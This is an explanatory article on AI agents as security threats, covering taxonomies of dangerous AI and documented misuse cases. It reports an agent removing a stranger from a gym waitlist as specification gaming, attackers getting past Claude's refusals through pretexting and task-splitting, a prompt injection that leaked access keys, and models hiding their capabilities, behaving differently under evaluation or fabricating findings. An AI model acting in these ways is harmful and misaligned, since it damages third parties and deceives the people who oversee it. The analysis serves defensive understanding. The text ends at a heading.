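# AI agents as security threats: classifications of malicious and unpredictable behaviour, and methods of containment

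## AI agents as a problem for computer security

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command shell, a browser or an email account. People use agents to write software, answer customers and make bookings. Agents act on real computer systems and can damage them. Government security agencies now write guidance on agents in the vocabulary they developed for hackers and viruses. That vocabulary only partly fits, because computer security developed to defend systems against people who mean harm. An agent can do harm on a criminal's orders or because an outsider has tampered with the text it reads, but it can also do harm that nobody ordered.

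### From instruction to effect

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The US standards body NIST calls this software "scaffolding". Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions".

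The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and supplies its inputs, such as the address of a web page and the data to submit there. The harness executes the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops the cycle.

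A small Australian case from August 2026 shows how an ordinary request can lead an agent to exploit a security weakness. A man whom ABC News called Andrew, who worked for a firm that develops AI products, asked his agent to book a place in a popular early-morning gym class. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude model through a platform called OpenClaw. According to CybersecAsia, citing the ABC report, the agent examined the booking service, found a weakness in its authentication (the check on who is making a request) and reserved classes months earlier than the gym meant to allow. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian incident-response organisation, says it was weeks earlier. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could improve his position. The agent removed another member from the list, which its messages described as a test of its capabilities, and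 could not put that person back.

In this second episode, the user only asked a question. The agent's tool calls were requests to the gym's website, and they caused a stranger to lose a place. The access controls that failed were the gym's, because its website enforced its rules too weakly to stop a program that searched for a way around them.

A chatbot running the same model could have given Andrew bad advice, but he would then have had to act on it himself. NIST distinguishes agents by their ability to affect "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the AI system itself. Its request excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. In Andrew's case, the external state was an entry in the gym's booking records.

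Ordinary malware has its harmful behaviour written in advance, so an analyst who obtains a copy can study that behaviour in the code. Nobody programmed the agent to remove a gym member. The model generated that step during the task and might not do so again, because the same request can lead a model to different actions on different occasions. Defenders therefore have little known malicious code to search for.

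Even the label for the event is debatable. AUSCERT described it as probably the country's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, classified it as "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. Both descriptions are fair, because AUSCERT's is based on what happened to the gym's system and the Directorate's on how it happened.

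### Where an agent strains the threat model

Security work normally starts from a threat model, which states what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides it into an asset, an intentional adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For agents, it helps to separate five parts: asset, adversary, access, capability and intent.

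The asset is the easiest to fill in. The agent is itself an asset, because its model, memory and keys to other services are worth stealing. Everything it can reach also needs protection from it, including things that belong to people who have never dealt with its operator, like the gym member. Some of these things are outside computing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists unauthorised payments and the movement of physical machinery among the possible harms.

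AI agents change computer security most through the access they have. Defenders put much of their effort into keeping intruders out, but an agent starts inside, with valid credentials from its operator. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, gives a plausible hypothetical example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf.

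An agent's capability is hard to estimate because developers may not know everything a model can do before they deploy it, and because agents work fast. The six agencies warn that agent processes can "outpace human monitoring capability", and that agents leave long logs in which it is hard to find the entries that matter. Requiring a person to approve each action would slow agents to the pace of human review, but people would lose the speed they wanted from an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

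An agent's intent is hard to infer from its behaviour. The six agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid reboots. In a log this could look like sabotage, although the agent is literally following a badly specified goal. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. The agencies note that models may act differently during an evaluation, and that some have given false information or hidden their capabilities. Defenders often cannot include intent in their threat model, and have to plan around what the agent could do with the access it has.

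That leaves the adversary, and sometimes there isn't one.

### Three roles

An attacker can use an agent as a tool. This is misuse, or harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that malicious actors build AI models directly into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop attack software. Because the attacker operates the agent and does not want to contain it, safeguards must come from the company that supplies the model and be built into the systems under attack.

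An outsider can also hijack a trusted agent whose operator is honest. The attacker reaches the agent through what it reads, often by prompt injection (planting text in a web page or message so that the agent treats it as an instruction). In tests for this weakness, NIST staff planted an instruction to send phishing emails to the people in the user's meetings. They were frequently able to make the agent comply across this and two other new areas of risk.

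The agent can also be the source of the harm itself. This includes misalignment, in which a system pursues ends or uses means that its developers or users did not want. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", for the resulting event, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes harm caused primarily by a prompt injection or by a backdoor that someone deliberately placed in the model. The gym booking is a mild example of an agent being the source of harm, and the incidents at AI developers in 2026 include more serious ones.

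Some cases are hard to classify. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a company's update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the whole file system and deletes the logs. The insider uses the agent as a tool, but the agent belongs to the company, and narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. It makes most sense to count this as hijacking, because the operator is honest and the attacker, who isn't entitled to give such orders, uses the operator's access rights.

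Official documents on agent security differ in scope. NIST's January request covers hijacking, backdoors and uncompromised models that still threaten security, but expressly excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Under the joint guidance of October, only actions that an agent takes without instruction count as incidents.

### Does AI safety belong to cybersecurity?

The idea that a program's intelligence could itself be the security problem is older than working agents. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of the ways information can cause harm, defines an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer-related risk in which the threat comes mainly from "the cognitive sophistication of the program" and only secondarily from the actuators it starts with (the means by which it acts on the world). For example, a superintelligence that could only exchange text with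 its keepers might still escape by hacking or by persuading its keepers to release it. Bostrom classes a self-launching vehicle loaded with missiles as a robot hazard instead, because the danger comes from the missiles.

Bostrom thought only a very advanced program could pose a significant threat in this way. The gym agent fits the definition on a tiny scale, because its actuator, a connection to a website, is usually harmless, and the damage came from the use the model worked out for it.

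Bostrom did not regard AI hazards as a branch of computer security. His catalogue lists viruses, worms and hacking under a separate heading, "information system hazards", and includes AI hazards there only in special cases, such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. The risks that arise from intelligence in general seemed to him too varied to group with malfunctioning networks.

*Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists "hazardous intelligent software" among its keywords. The term extends the idea of malware. Viruses, spyware, Trojan horses and worms are hazardous software, and giving such software real intelligence would make it hazardous intelligent software, with risks that ordinary malware does not carry. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) called AI safety research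 "a significant sub-field of cybersecurity".

Yampolskiy used that phrase in reply to critics who held that the supposed dangers of AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. He answered that this criticism does not apply to systems that somebody makes dangerous on purpose. Such systems involve a human adversary, so it is close to obvious that they belong to cybersecurity. Yampolskiy acknowledges in the same paper that most AI safety work of the time dealt with poor design, and his table of pathways to dangerous AI includes mistakes and accidents as well as malice. He asserts without argument that the whole field of AI safety belongs to cybersecurity.

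Lin, Sun and Shroff argue that safety and security should be kept apart as fields because the tools for one may be worthless for the other. They define safety as protection from unintended harm and security as protection from intentional attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), a short value that anyone can compute from *m* by a public formula. Bob receives *m′* and checks whether CRC(*m′*) = *S*. This catches accidental corruption from noise on the line, but Eve can alter the message on purpose and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody can produce without the secret key *k*. A self-driving car can be safe in normal conditions but still open to a remote hacker, and a medical system can keep its data secure but still harm patients through bias.

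The argument is sound for biased medical systems, which a firewall can't fix, but it is weaker for agents. Lin and colleagues group misaligned objectives with noise as non-malicious failures, but an agent with a misaligned objective, unlike noise, can search for a way past a safeguard. If it tries one route after another towards its goal, it will recompute the checksum if that helps, even without malice. The gym's booking limits may have been adequate for members who picked the wrong week, but they failed against a program that probed the service behind them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on testing artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities in all areas), describes such cases, which are neither malicious nor random, as "security risks arising from accidents and defects".

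*AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, treats AI safety as only partly similar to computer security. Designers in both fields must expect clever moves they did not foresee. But unlike a bank's security staff, who cannot shape the burglars they guard against, AI designers also build the potential opponent, and their task is to configure it so that it never becomes one.

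AI safety may be a sub-field of cybersecurity, but its measure of success is far stricter. According to *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety aims for none, a level of performance that the paper calls unachievable.

The agencies have not settled the definitions, but the six behind the May 2026 guidance tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems run on software, hardware and networks like any other system. NIST, NSA and CISA add that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and that the two are "not coextensive". Both points seem right. The claim that AI safety is a sub-field of computer security is too broad to describe everything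 AI safety studies, but it holds up well as advice about which methods to try first on an agent with a shell and a network connection.

### The borrowed methods

Containment is any arrangement that limits what an AI system can affect or reveal, whatever it tries to do. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces the idea to a 1973 computer security problem about stopping a program from leaking data. One means of containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running untrusted code or an agent so that any damage stays inside.

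Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. A calendar assistant that serves one person at a time but can read everyone's meetings breaks this rule. Defence in depth means using several independent protections, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet, because two filters with the same weakness will miss the same attacks.

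The gym case shows why a single layer of protection is not enough. An ordinary member's account should not have permission to remove other members, but the agent removed one because the website did not enforce that limit. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved. That check would have worked regardless of flaws in the gym's software, provided the harness waited for approval before letting the agent act.

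## Classifying dangerous AI by how it became dangerous

An agent can be a tool, a hijacked program or the source of the harm, but these roles don't explain how it became dangerous. In 2015 Yampolskiy made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify how AI becomes dangerous. He thought the familiar film scenario, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely. MIT researchers later started from his table when they classified more than 1,700 AI risks, and encountered several problems with it.

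### Eight pathways

Yampolskiy sorts systems by when they became dangerous, before or after deployment, and by what made them dangerous. He recognises three external causes (a deliberate act, a mistake and the system's surroundings) and one internal cause, self-modification, which he labels "independently". This gives eight categories, which he letters a to h. An asterisk below marks an example that was speculative when he wrote.

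| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) A military builds a cyber weapon | (b) A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI* |
| By mistake | (c) A programmer leaves a bug in the code | (d) The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | (e) Astronomers receive an AI in a signal from space* | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps an AI friendly* |
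| Independently | (g) An AI rewrites itself and drops its built-in rules* | (h) A superhuman AI pretends to be harmless for years* |

The deliberate cases had the most evidence. Militaries already used drones and cyber weapons, though a person still decided whether to kill. Yampolskiy also cited a news report about a program that bought illegal goods on hidden internet sites. Cell (a) includes the hazardous intelligent software he had described earlier and sabotage by anyone with access to a system during development, even a janitor.

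Cell (b) is for systems that were safe on release but that someone later misused. The simplest way to misuse a system is to order it to do something illegal, which people now do in real attacks. In the medical example, a hacker flips one sign in the fitness function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing, and a program meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. Yampolskiy also imagined activists freeing an unsafe AI from a laboratory because they believed all intelligent beings should be free.

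Design mistakes were probably the most discussed problem at the time. Besides bugs, cell (c) includes goals that conflict with human values and the failure to build a system that its designers can correct later, which makes all the other mistakes harder to repair. Cell (d) includes Yampolskiy's example of a speech program that confuses "recognize speech" with "wreck a nice beach", as well as user commands that are obviously disastrous in retrospect. Ordinary software already failed in these ways. Only the more extreme consequences were speculative, such as a question-answering AI that seizes computing power to do its job, regardless of the harm.

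The environmental cases are the weakest part of the table. Cell (e) is entirely speculative. It contains the signal from space, minds found by searching at random through possible programs, and code compiled from junk DNA. Cell (f) starts from a real fault, since cosmic rays and manufacturing defects occasionally flip bits in hardware. But the danger depends on a design in which a single bit makes the system friendly, and Yampolskiy called this statistically highly unlikely.

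In cells (g) and (h), an AI improves itself until it has goals of its own. Yampolskiy admitted that deployment is a blurry dividing line for such a system, and in effect replaced it with the point at which the AI passes human intelligence. His one real example, a mild one, was IBM's Watson, a question-answering program that had picked up swearing from bad data. The example fits poorly because people chose the data, so the swearing looks more like the result of a mistake. The long pretence in cell (h) is less far-fetched than it was in 2015, now that security agencies warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation.

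### Why Yampolskiy ranked malice first

Yampolskiy concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every flaw that might otherwise arise by accident. He thought little could be done about cells (a) and (b) once AI is widespread, at least until the law treats creating malevolent AI as a crime. He also thought it very unlikely that an early, benevolent superintelligence would prevent later malevolent ones.

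This argument holds for two designers of equal ability. If their abilities differ, a careless laboratory with the best model may produce something worse than a criminal with a poor one. The argument also covers only the worst case, not how often each case occurs.

A better argument for part of his conclusion is that saboteurs, unlike bugs, can adapt to the tests meant to catch them. But an AI that hides its goals can adapt too, so by that standard cells (g) and (h) are as hard to defend against as (a) and (b).

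If deliberate design is the worst case, researchers have to decide whether to write about it. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) argued that they should. Computer-security researchers publish both attacks and defences, and each side learns from the other. AI safety had hundreds of papers about building a safe machine but, as far as Pistono and Yampolskiy knew, none about a malevolent one. In a popular article from the same year, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy compared the work to medical research on how diseases arise and spread.

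The two withheld design details that would be useful to malicious actors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable. The comparison with computer security is weakest on the last condition. Publishing a software flaw does some good because the vendor can repair it, but nobody can patch a stranger's plan to build a harmful AI. The case for publishing warning signs is therefore stronger than the case for publishing methods.

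Pistono and Yampolskiy list several warning signs: connecting a system to the internet without testing it, giving it unlimited access to information (including personal data), giving it goals that nobody has checked for side effects, and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure such as power plants or financial markets. Two others are secrecy about the project and a lack of oversight by qualified experts.

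The paper attributes the technical signs to designers who are "ill-informed but not purposefully malevolent", so an inspector who finds them can act without first proving a motive. Some of the signs are no longer useful as warnings, because agents now normally have an internet connection and access to somebody's email, but missing tests and missing oversight are still informative.

### Sorting by who is accountable

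Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, found Yampolskiy's table useful but incomplete. He had assumed that the creators of an AI share one intention, and sometimes they don't. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Yampolskiy noted that AIs that are safe individually can be dangerous as a group. But he made this point under cell (h), when discussing self-modifying superintelligences, and trading programs can cause a crash without modifying themselves.

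Critch and Russell borrowed a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis. They start from the outcome to be avoided, here harm to a whole society, and divide the possibilities with yes-or-no questions until every case has a place. There are six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. Bigger than expected: such a group exists, but it did not expect a major impact on society.
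3. Worse than expected: it expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
4. Willful indifference: it foresaw the risk and went ahead without intending harm.
5. Criminal weaponization: it intended harm and was not acting for a state.
6. State weaponization: it intended harm and was acting for a state.

Fictional stories illustrate most of these types. In one for type 3, a technology company offers an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains each draft to the user. The assistant learns from how often people send its drafts. People send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous about offending somebody, so the assistant gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust each other. Nobody at the company wanted this, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern.

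The tree is exhaustive, but Critch and Russell point out that this is easy to achieve. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive, but useless. They write that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it "reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions". Type 1 meets that standard because regulating companies one at a time would not prevent a crash that arises from their interactions.

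The tree has a large gap for agent security because its questions are about the people who created the technology. It fits poorly when a criminal misuses a commercial agent whose makers meant well. A literal reading puts that case under type 2 or 3, alongside accidents, and keeps type 5 for criminals who build their own AI. The tree also has no branch for what the AI did without instruction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that the scheme has no variable for whether humans are involved in causing the catastrophe, or how many are.

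### The MIT repository

The AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere extracted from other people's lists. Its fourth version went live in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers built it, and a March 2026 revision gives figures for 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers classify the risks separately by kind of harm and by cause.

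For the causal part, they started with Yampolskiy's table because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, but they had to change it when they applied it to the data. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor", then with "entity" after a reviewer objected that a tool is not an actor. They also dropped the environment column because coders were using it only for risks in which nobody acted.

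Three variables remain. "Entity" records whether a human or an AI made the decision or took the action that caused the risk. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is Yampolskiy's distinction between before and after deployment. Each variable has a third value, "other", for risks that are mixed or unclear.

| Variable | Share of risks in the March 2026 version |
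|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is humans intentionally causing harm after deployment. AI systems unintentionally causing harm after deployment is next, at 14%. AI systems intentionally causing harm after deployment accounts for only 5%.

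### A deleted database

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its databases. An engineer tells it to clear out the old customer records, referring to a test copy. The agent misreads the order and deletes the live database.

| Scheme | Where the deletion belongs | Where the scheme locates the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Cell (d): by mistake, after deployment | Outside the AI, in its design or its orders |
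| Critch and Russell | Nowhere, or type 3 if the harm reached a whole society | The developers and what they expected |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The AI |

The three schemes blame different parties for the same event, and each placement is open to dispute.

Yampolskiy lists misinterpreted commands under (d), which would place this case there, but his rows are supposed to record when a system became dangerous. If its training had left this agent too ready to act on an ambiguous order, it was dangerous before anyone deployed it, and the case belongs in (c). Yampolskiy's list for (d) also includes undetected bugs and design mistakes, which must have been there before release, so he sorts some cases by when the flaw arose and others by when it became apparent.

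The loss of one company's records is too small a harm for Critch and Russell's tree, but the tree would apply if the same product deleted records at thousands of hospitals. That case would be type 3, or type 4 if the developers had foreseen a substantial risk and released the product anyway, even though the agent's behaviour would be exactly the same. It would be type 1 if one firm had trained the model, another had written the harness and the hospitals had set the permissions, so that no single group was primarily accountable.

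The repository's "unintentional" label is hard to apply. The agent meant to delete a database, and the deletion was the expected outcome of its goal, but nobody expected the company to lose its live data. Whether this counts as intentional depends on whether the coder takes the agent's point of view or the company's. An incident report that blames the engineer for giving the agent permission to delete live data would also change the entity from AI to human. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. This is a sensible rule for a literature review, but it makes the label depend on who wrote the account.

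Another weakness is that both schemes give the same labels to attacks that need different defences. An outsider might plant an order to delete the database in a document that the agent reads, or a criminal might tell their own agent to destroy somebody's data. Yampolskiy puts both cases in cell (b), and the repository classes both as human, intentional and after deployment. The defences must differ because the operator is honest only in the first case.

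### Overlap, intent and probability

Yampolskiy wrote that most of the problems he reported could fit several categories, and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur. Slattery and colleagues allow only one value per variable, so the overlap shows up in the 20 to 30% of risks they had to label "other". A single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

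Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that catastrophes usually combine errors at several levels, from regulation down to the operator, but they think most accidents have a main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. Their example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car shows how hard the main contributor can be to identify. They first use the crash to illustrate operator error, because the safety driver was not watching the road, but later say the clear lesson is that the car's software should recognise pedestrians better.

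*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that aviation investigators classify causes at four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. An investigator can record a cause at every level instead of having to choose only one. For the deleted database, the causes might be a company policy of giving agents full access, a manager who never reviewed it, two databases with similar names, and the deletion itself.

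Intent is harder to classify because it isn't clear what the word means for a model. When the MIT team first translated Yampolskiy's table into codes, they treated everything in his "independently" column as unintentional, since no person wanted it. The finished repository classes 52% of the risks in which an AI pursues its own goals against human ones as intentional and only 14% as unintentional. The danger is much the same in both, but the later definition allows the AI itself to have the intention.

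*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, has a more usable test. It separates misalignment, in which a system takes actions that it knows its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising. The deleted database is a mistake by this test, unless the agent knew that the engineer meant the test copy. It is difficult to establish what a model knew, but this is at least a factual question, and the answer affects the remedy. According to the paper, ordinary safety practices such as testing should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Its first line of defence against misalignment is good oversight.

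None of the three schemes gives a probability for any of its categories. Turchin and Denkenberger, whose table is much larger, also leave relative probabilities to future work. The repository's percentages show how often authors describe a risk, not how likely it is. If ten authors copy the same worry from each other, it counts ten times. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity.

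Reports of real incidents give a different distribution. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which applies the same causal scheme to the public AI Incident Database, about half of all incidents are intentional and only 2% occurred before deployment. The initiative's *incident timeline* shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. These figures aren't probabilities either. A language model assigned the labels, although it agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Reporting is voluntary, and the most common type of system in the data makes deepfake videos, so the figures are better evidence about fraud than about agents with access to a company's servers.

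The 2% is an especially unreliable guide to agents, because outsiders seldom see what happens inside a laboratory and because deployment is defined narrowly. Yampolskiy never defined the term, so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean use by end users rather than only by developers. An agent that an AI company runs internally is therefore still "pre-deployment", even if it has credentials and a network connection and can damage real systems.

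### What the schemes are good for

Classification by cause works best as a checklist. A security team that goes through Yampolskiy's table will at least consider sabotage by its own staff and tampering with training data, which are easy to forget when the focus is on hackers. The team can use Critch and Russell's first branch to consider what happens when its agent interacts with other companies' agents.

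The schemes also help to assign work. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that identifying whose agency is behind a risk shows whether prevention should target scientists, states or the AI itself. Knowing when a danger arises also helps, because only the developer can remove a flaw during training, while the company that deploys the agent decides what it may access.

Classifications by cause are a poor basis for deciding how tightly to contain a particular agent. That decision has to be made before anyone knows what will cause the next failure, and the same safeguard often works whatever the cause. If the database agent had lacked permission to delete live data, the records would have survived whether the agent had misread an order, followed a planted instruction or been hostile itself.

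## People who use AI agents to attack

Yampolskiy's table puts people who attack with AI in its "on purpose" cells but gives little detail about how they would do it. He was also one of 26 contributors to a more detailed forecast in 2018. AI companies and governments have since published enough cases to test that forecast.

### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It sorted attacks by what they threaten. Threats to digital security include hacking and online fraud. Threats to physical security include attacks with drones and other machines, such as making a self-driving car crash. Threats to political security include surveillance, propaganda and manipulated videos, which the report described as most worrying when used by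 authoritarian states.

Much of their argument was about labour. An ordinary phishing email is cheap because everyone gets the same text, and very few people fall for it. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one victim and poses as a friend or colleague. This works better but takes skilled work, so attackers have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few of them well. AI weakens that trade-off because it can do the research and writing more cheaply than a person, and because running more copies gets more of it done. From this and other properties of AI, Brundage and colleagues derived three changes:

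1. Existing threats expand. More people can carry out an attack, they can do it more often, and victims who were not worth the effort become worthwhile.
2. New threats appear. AI can do things that people can't, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Defenders who adopt AI systems also bring in new flaws for attackers to exploit.
3. The typical character of attacks alters. They become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

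### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

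People chose the targets and approved the major steps, while Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second.

According to the report, Claude worked for one to four hours in one part of the campaign, and a person worked for two to ten minutes. In another part, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest human times go with Claude's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the working time. These percentages don't reflect that people still decided whom to attack and what to steal.

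Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by giving Claude individual technical tasks without revealing their wider purpose. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, and began developing systems to detect attacks earlier. Account bans would not stop a group that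 runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because it needs no account.

Some outside researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their networks for the same intruder. His objection is hard to answer, because without these traces outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the AI's share of the work. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. That doubt is weaker now that other investigators have found agents doing similar work. Critics also pointed to the low success rate.

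### Degrees of autonomy

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Attackers still differ widely in how much they leave to the AI.

Some attackers use AI for clerical work in operations that already exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to try to make its routines more efficient and free of errors.

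Others direct an agent closely. A Russian espionage group, whose activity Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude helped research targets, build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while a person made each targeting decision. Agents also reworked the group's malware after security products detected it, so each new detection gained defenders less time than before.

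In the most autonomous attacks, agents work for hours or days with little supervision. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. One break-in affected so many customers because the provider had access to their data. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts it tied to the collective and contacted victims and authorities.

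More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic calls the two "separate axes", and in several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step. Autonomy mostly makes an attack cheaper and easier to repeat. The damage also depends on whose systems the attacker enters and what is in them.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of reported attacks, records how quickly the more autonomous kind has grown.

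| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The dataset classifies 25 of the 92 attacks in the last column as run by the AI on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous. In the other 197, AI only assisted a person. These are counts of published reports, so part of the growth may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

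### How the forecast held up

The first prediction, that existing threats would expand, has the best support. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would previously have required a team. Lower costs have also made less valuable victims worth attacking. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, and the victims included small and medium-sized companies, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

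New threats have also appeared, beginning with imitation. All five attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for 2023 involved faked voices or faces. Attackers later targeted other people's AI systems. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal the vendor's access keys to several companies' models. The attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

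The prediction about the character of attacks has held up less well. The Russian espionage group chose its victims carefully, but many other attackers let agents search the internet for anyone whose systems had a known weakness. Brundage and colleagues expected finer targeting in general, but also thought that cheap spear phishing could make attackers less selective, so this part of the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

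Attribution has become harder. The earlier prediction was that attackers would hide behind machines that act at a distance. Anthropic's investigators found another reason, which is that skill no longer reveals who is behind an operation, because one person with an agent can work at the level of a state service. Stolen access keys also make the activity look like that of the keys' owners. But attackers who use a company's model leave records with that company, and Anthropic identified two members of one Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

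There is less evidence outside the digital domain. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists state surveillance, influence campaigns and weapons software among the misuse that Anthropic shut down. In one influence campaign, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. AI made the propaganda cheaper to produce, as the forecast would suggest, but it was no more effective in this case, since few real readers responded.

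The predicted timing was also inaccurate. Brundage and colleagues considered the five years ending in early 2023, but the dataset has no attack before 2025 in which AI did the attack work itself.

### How much AI adds

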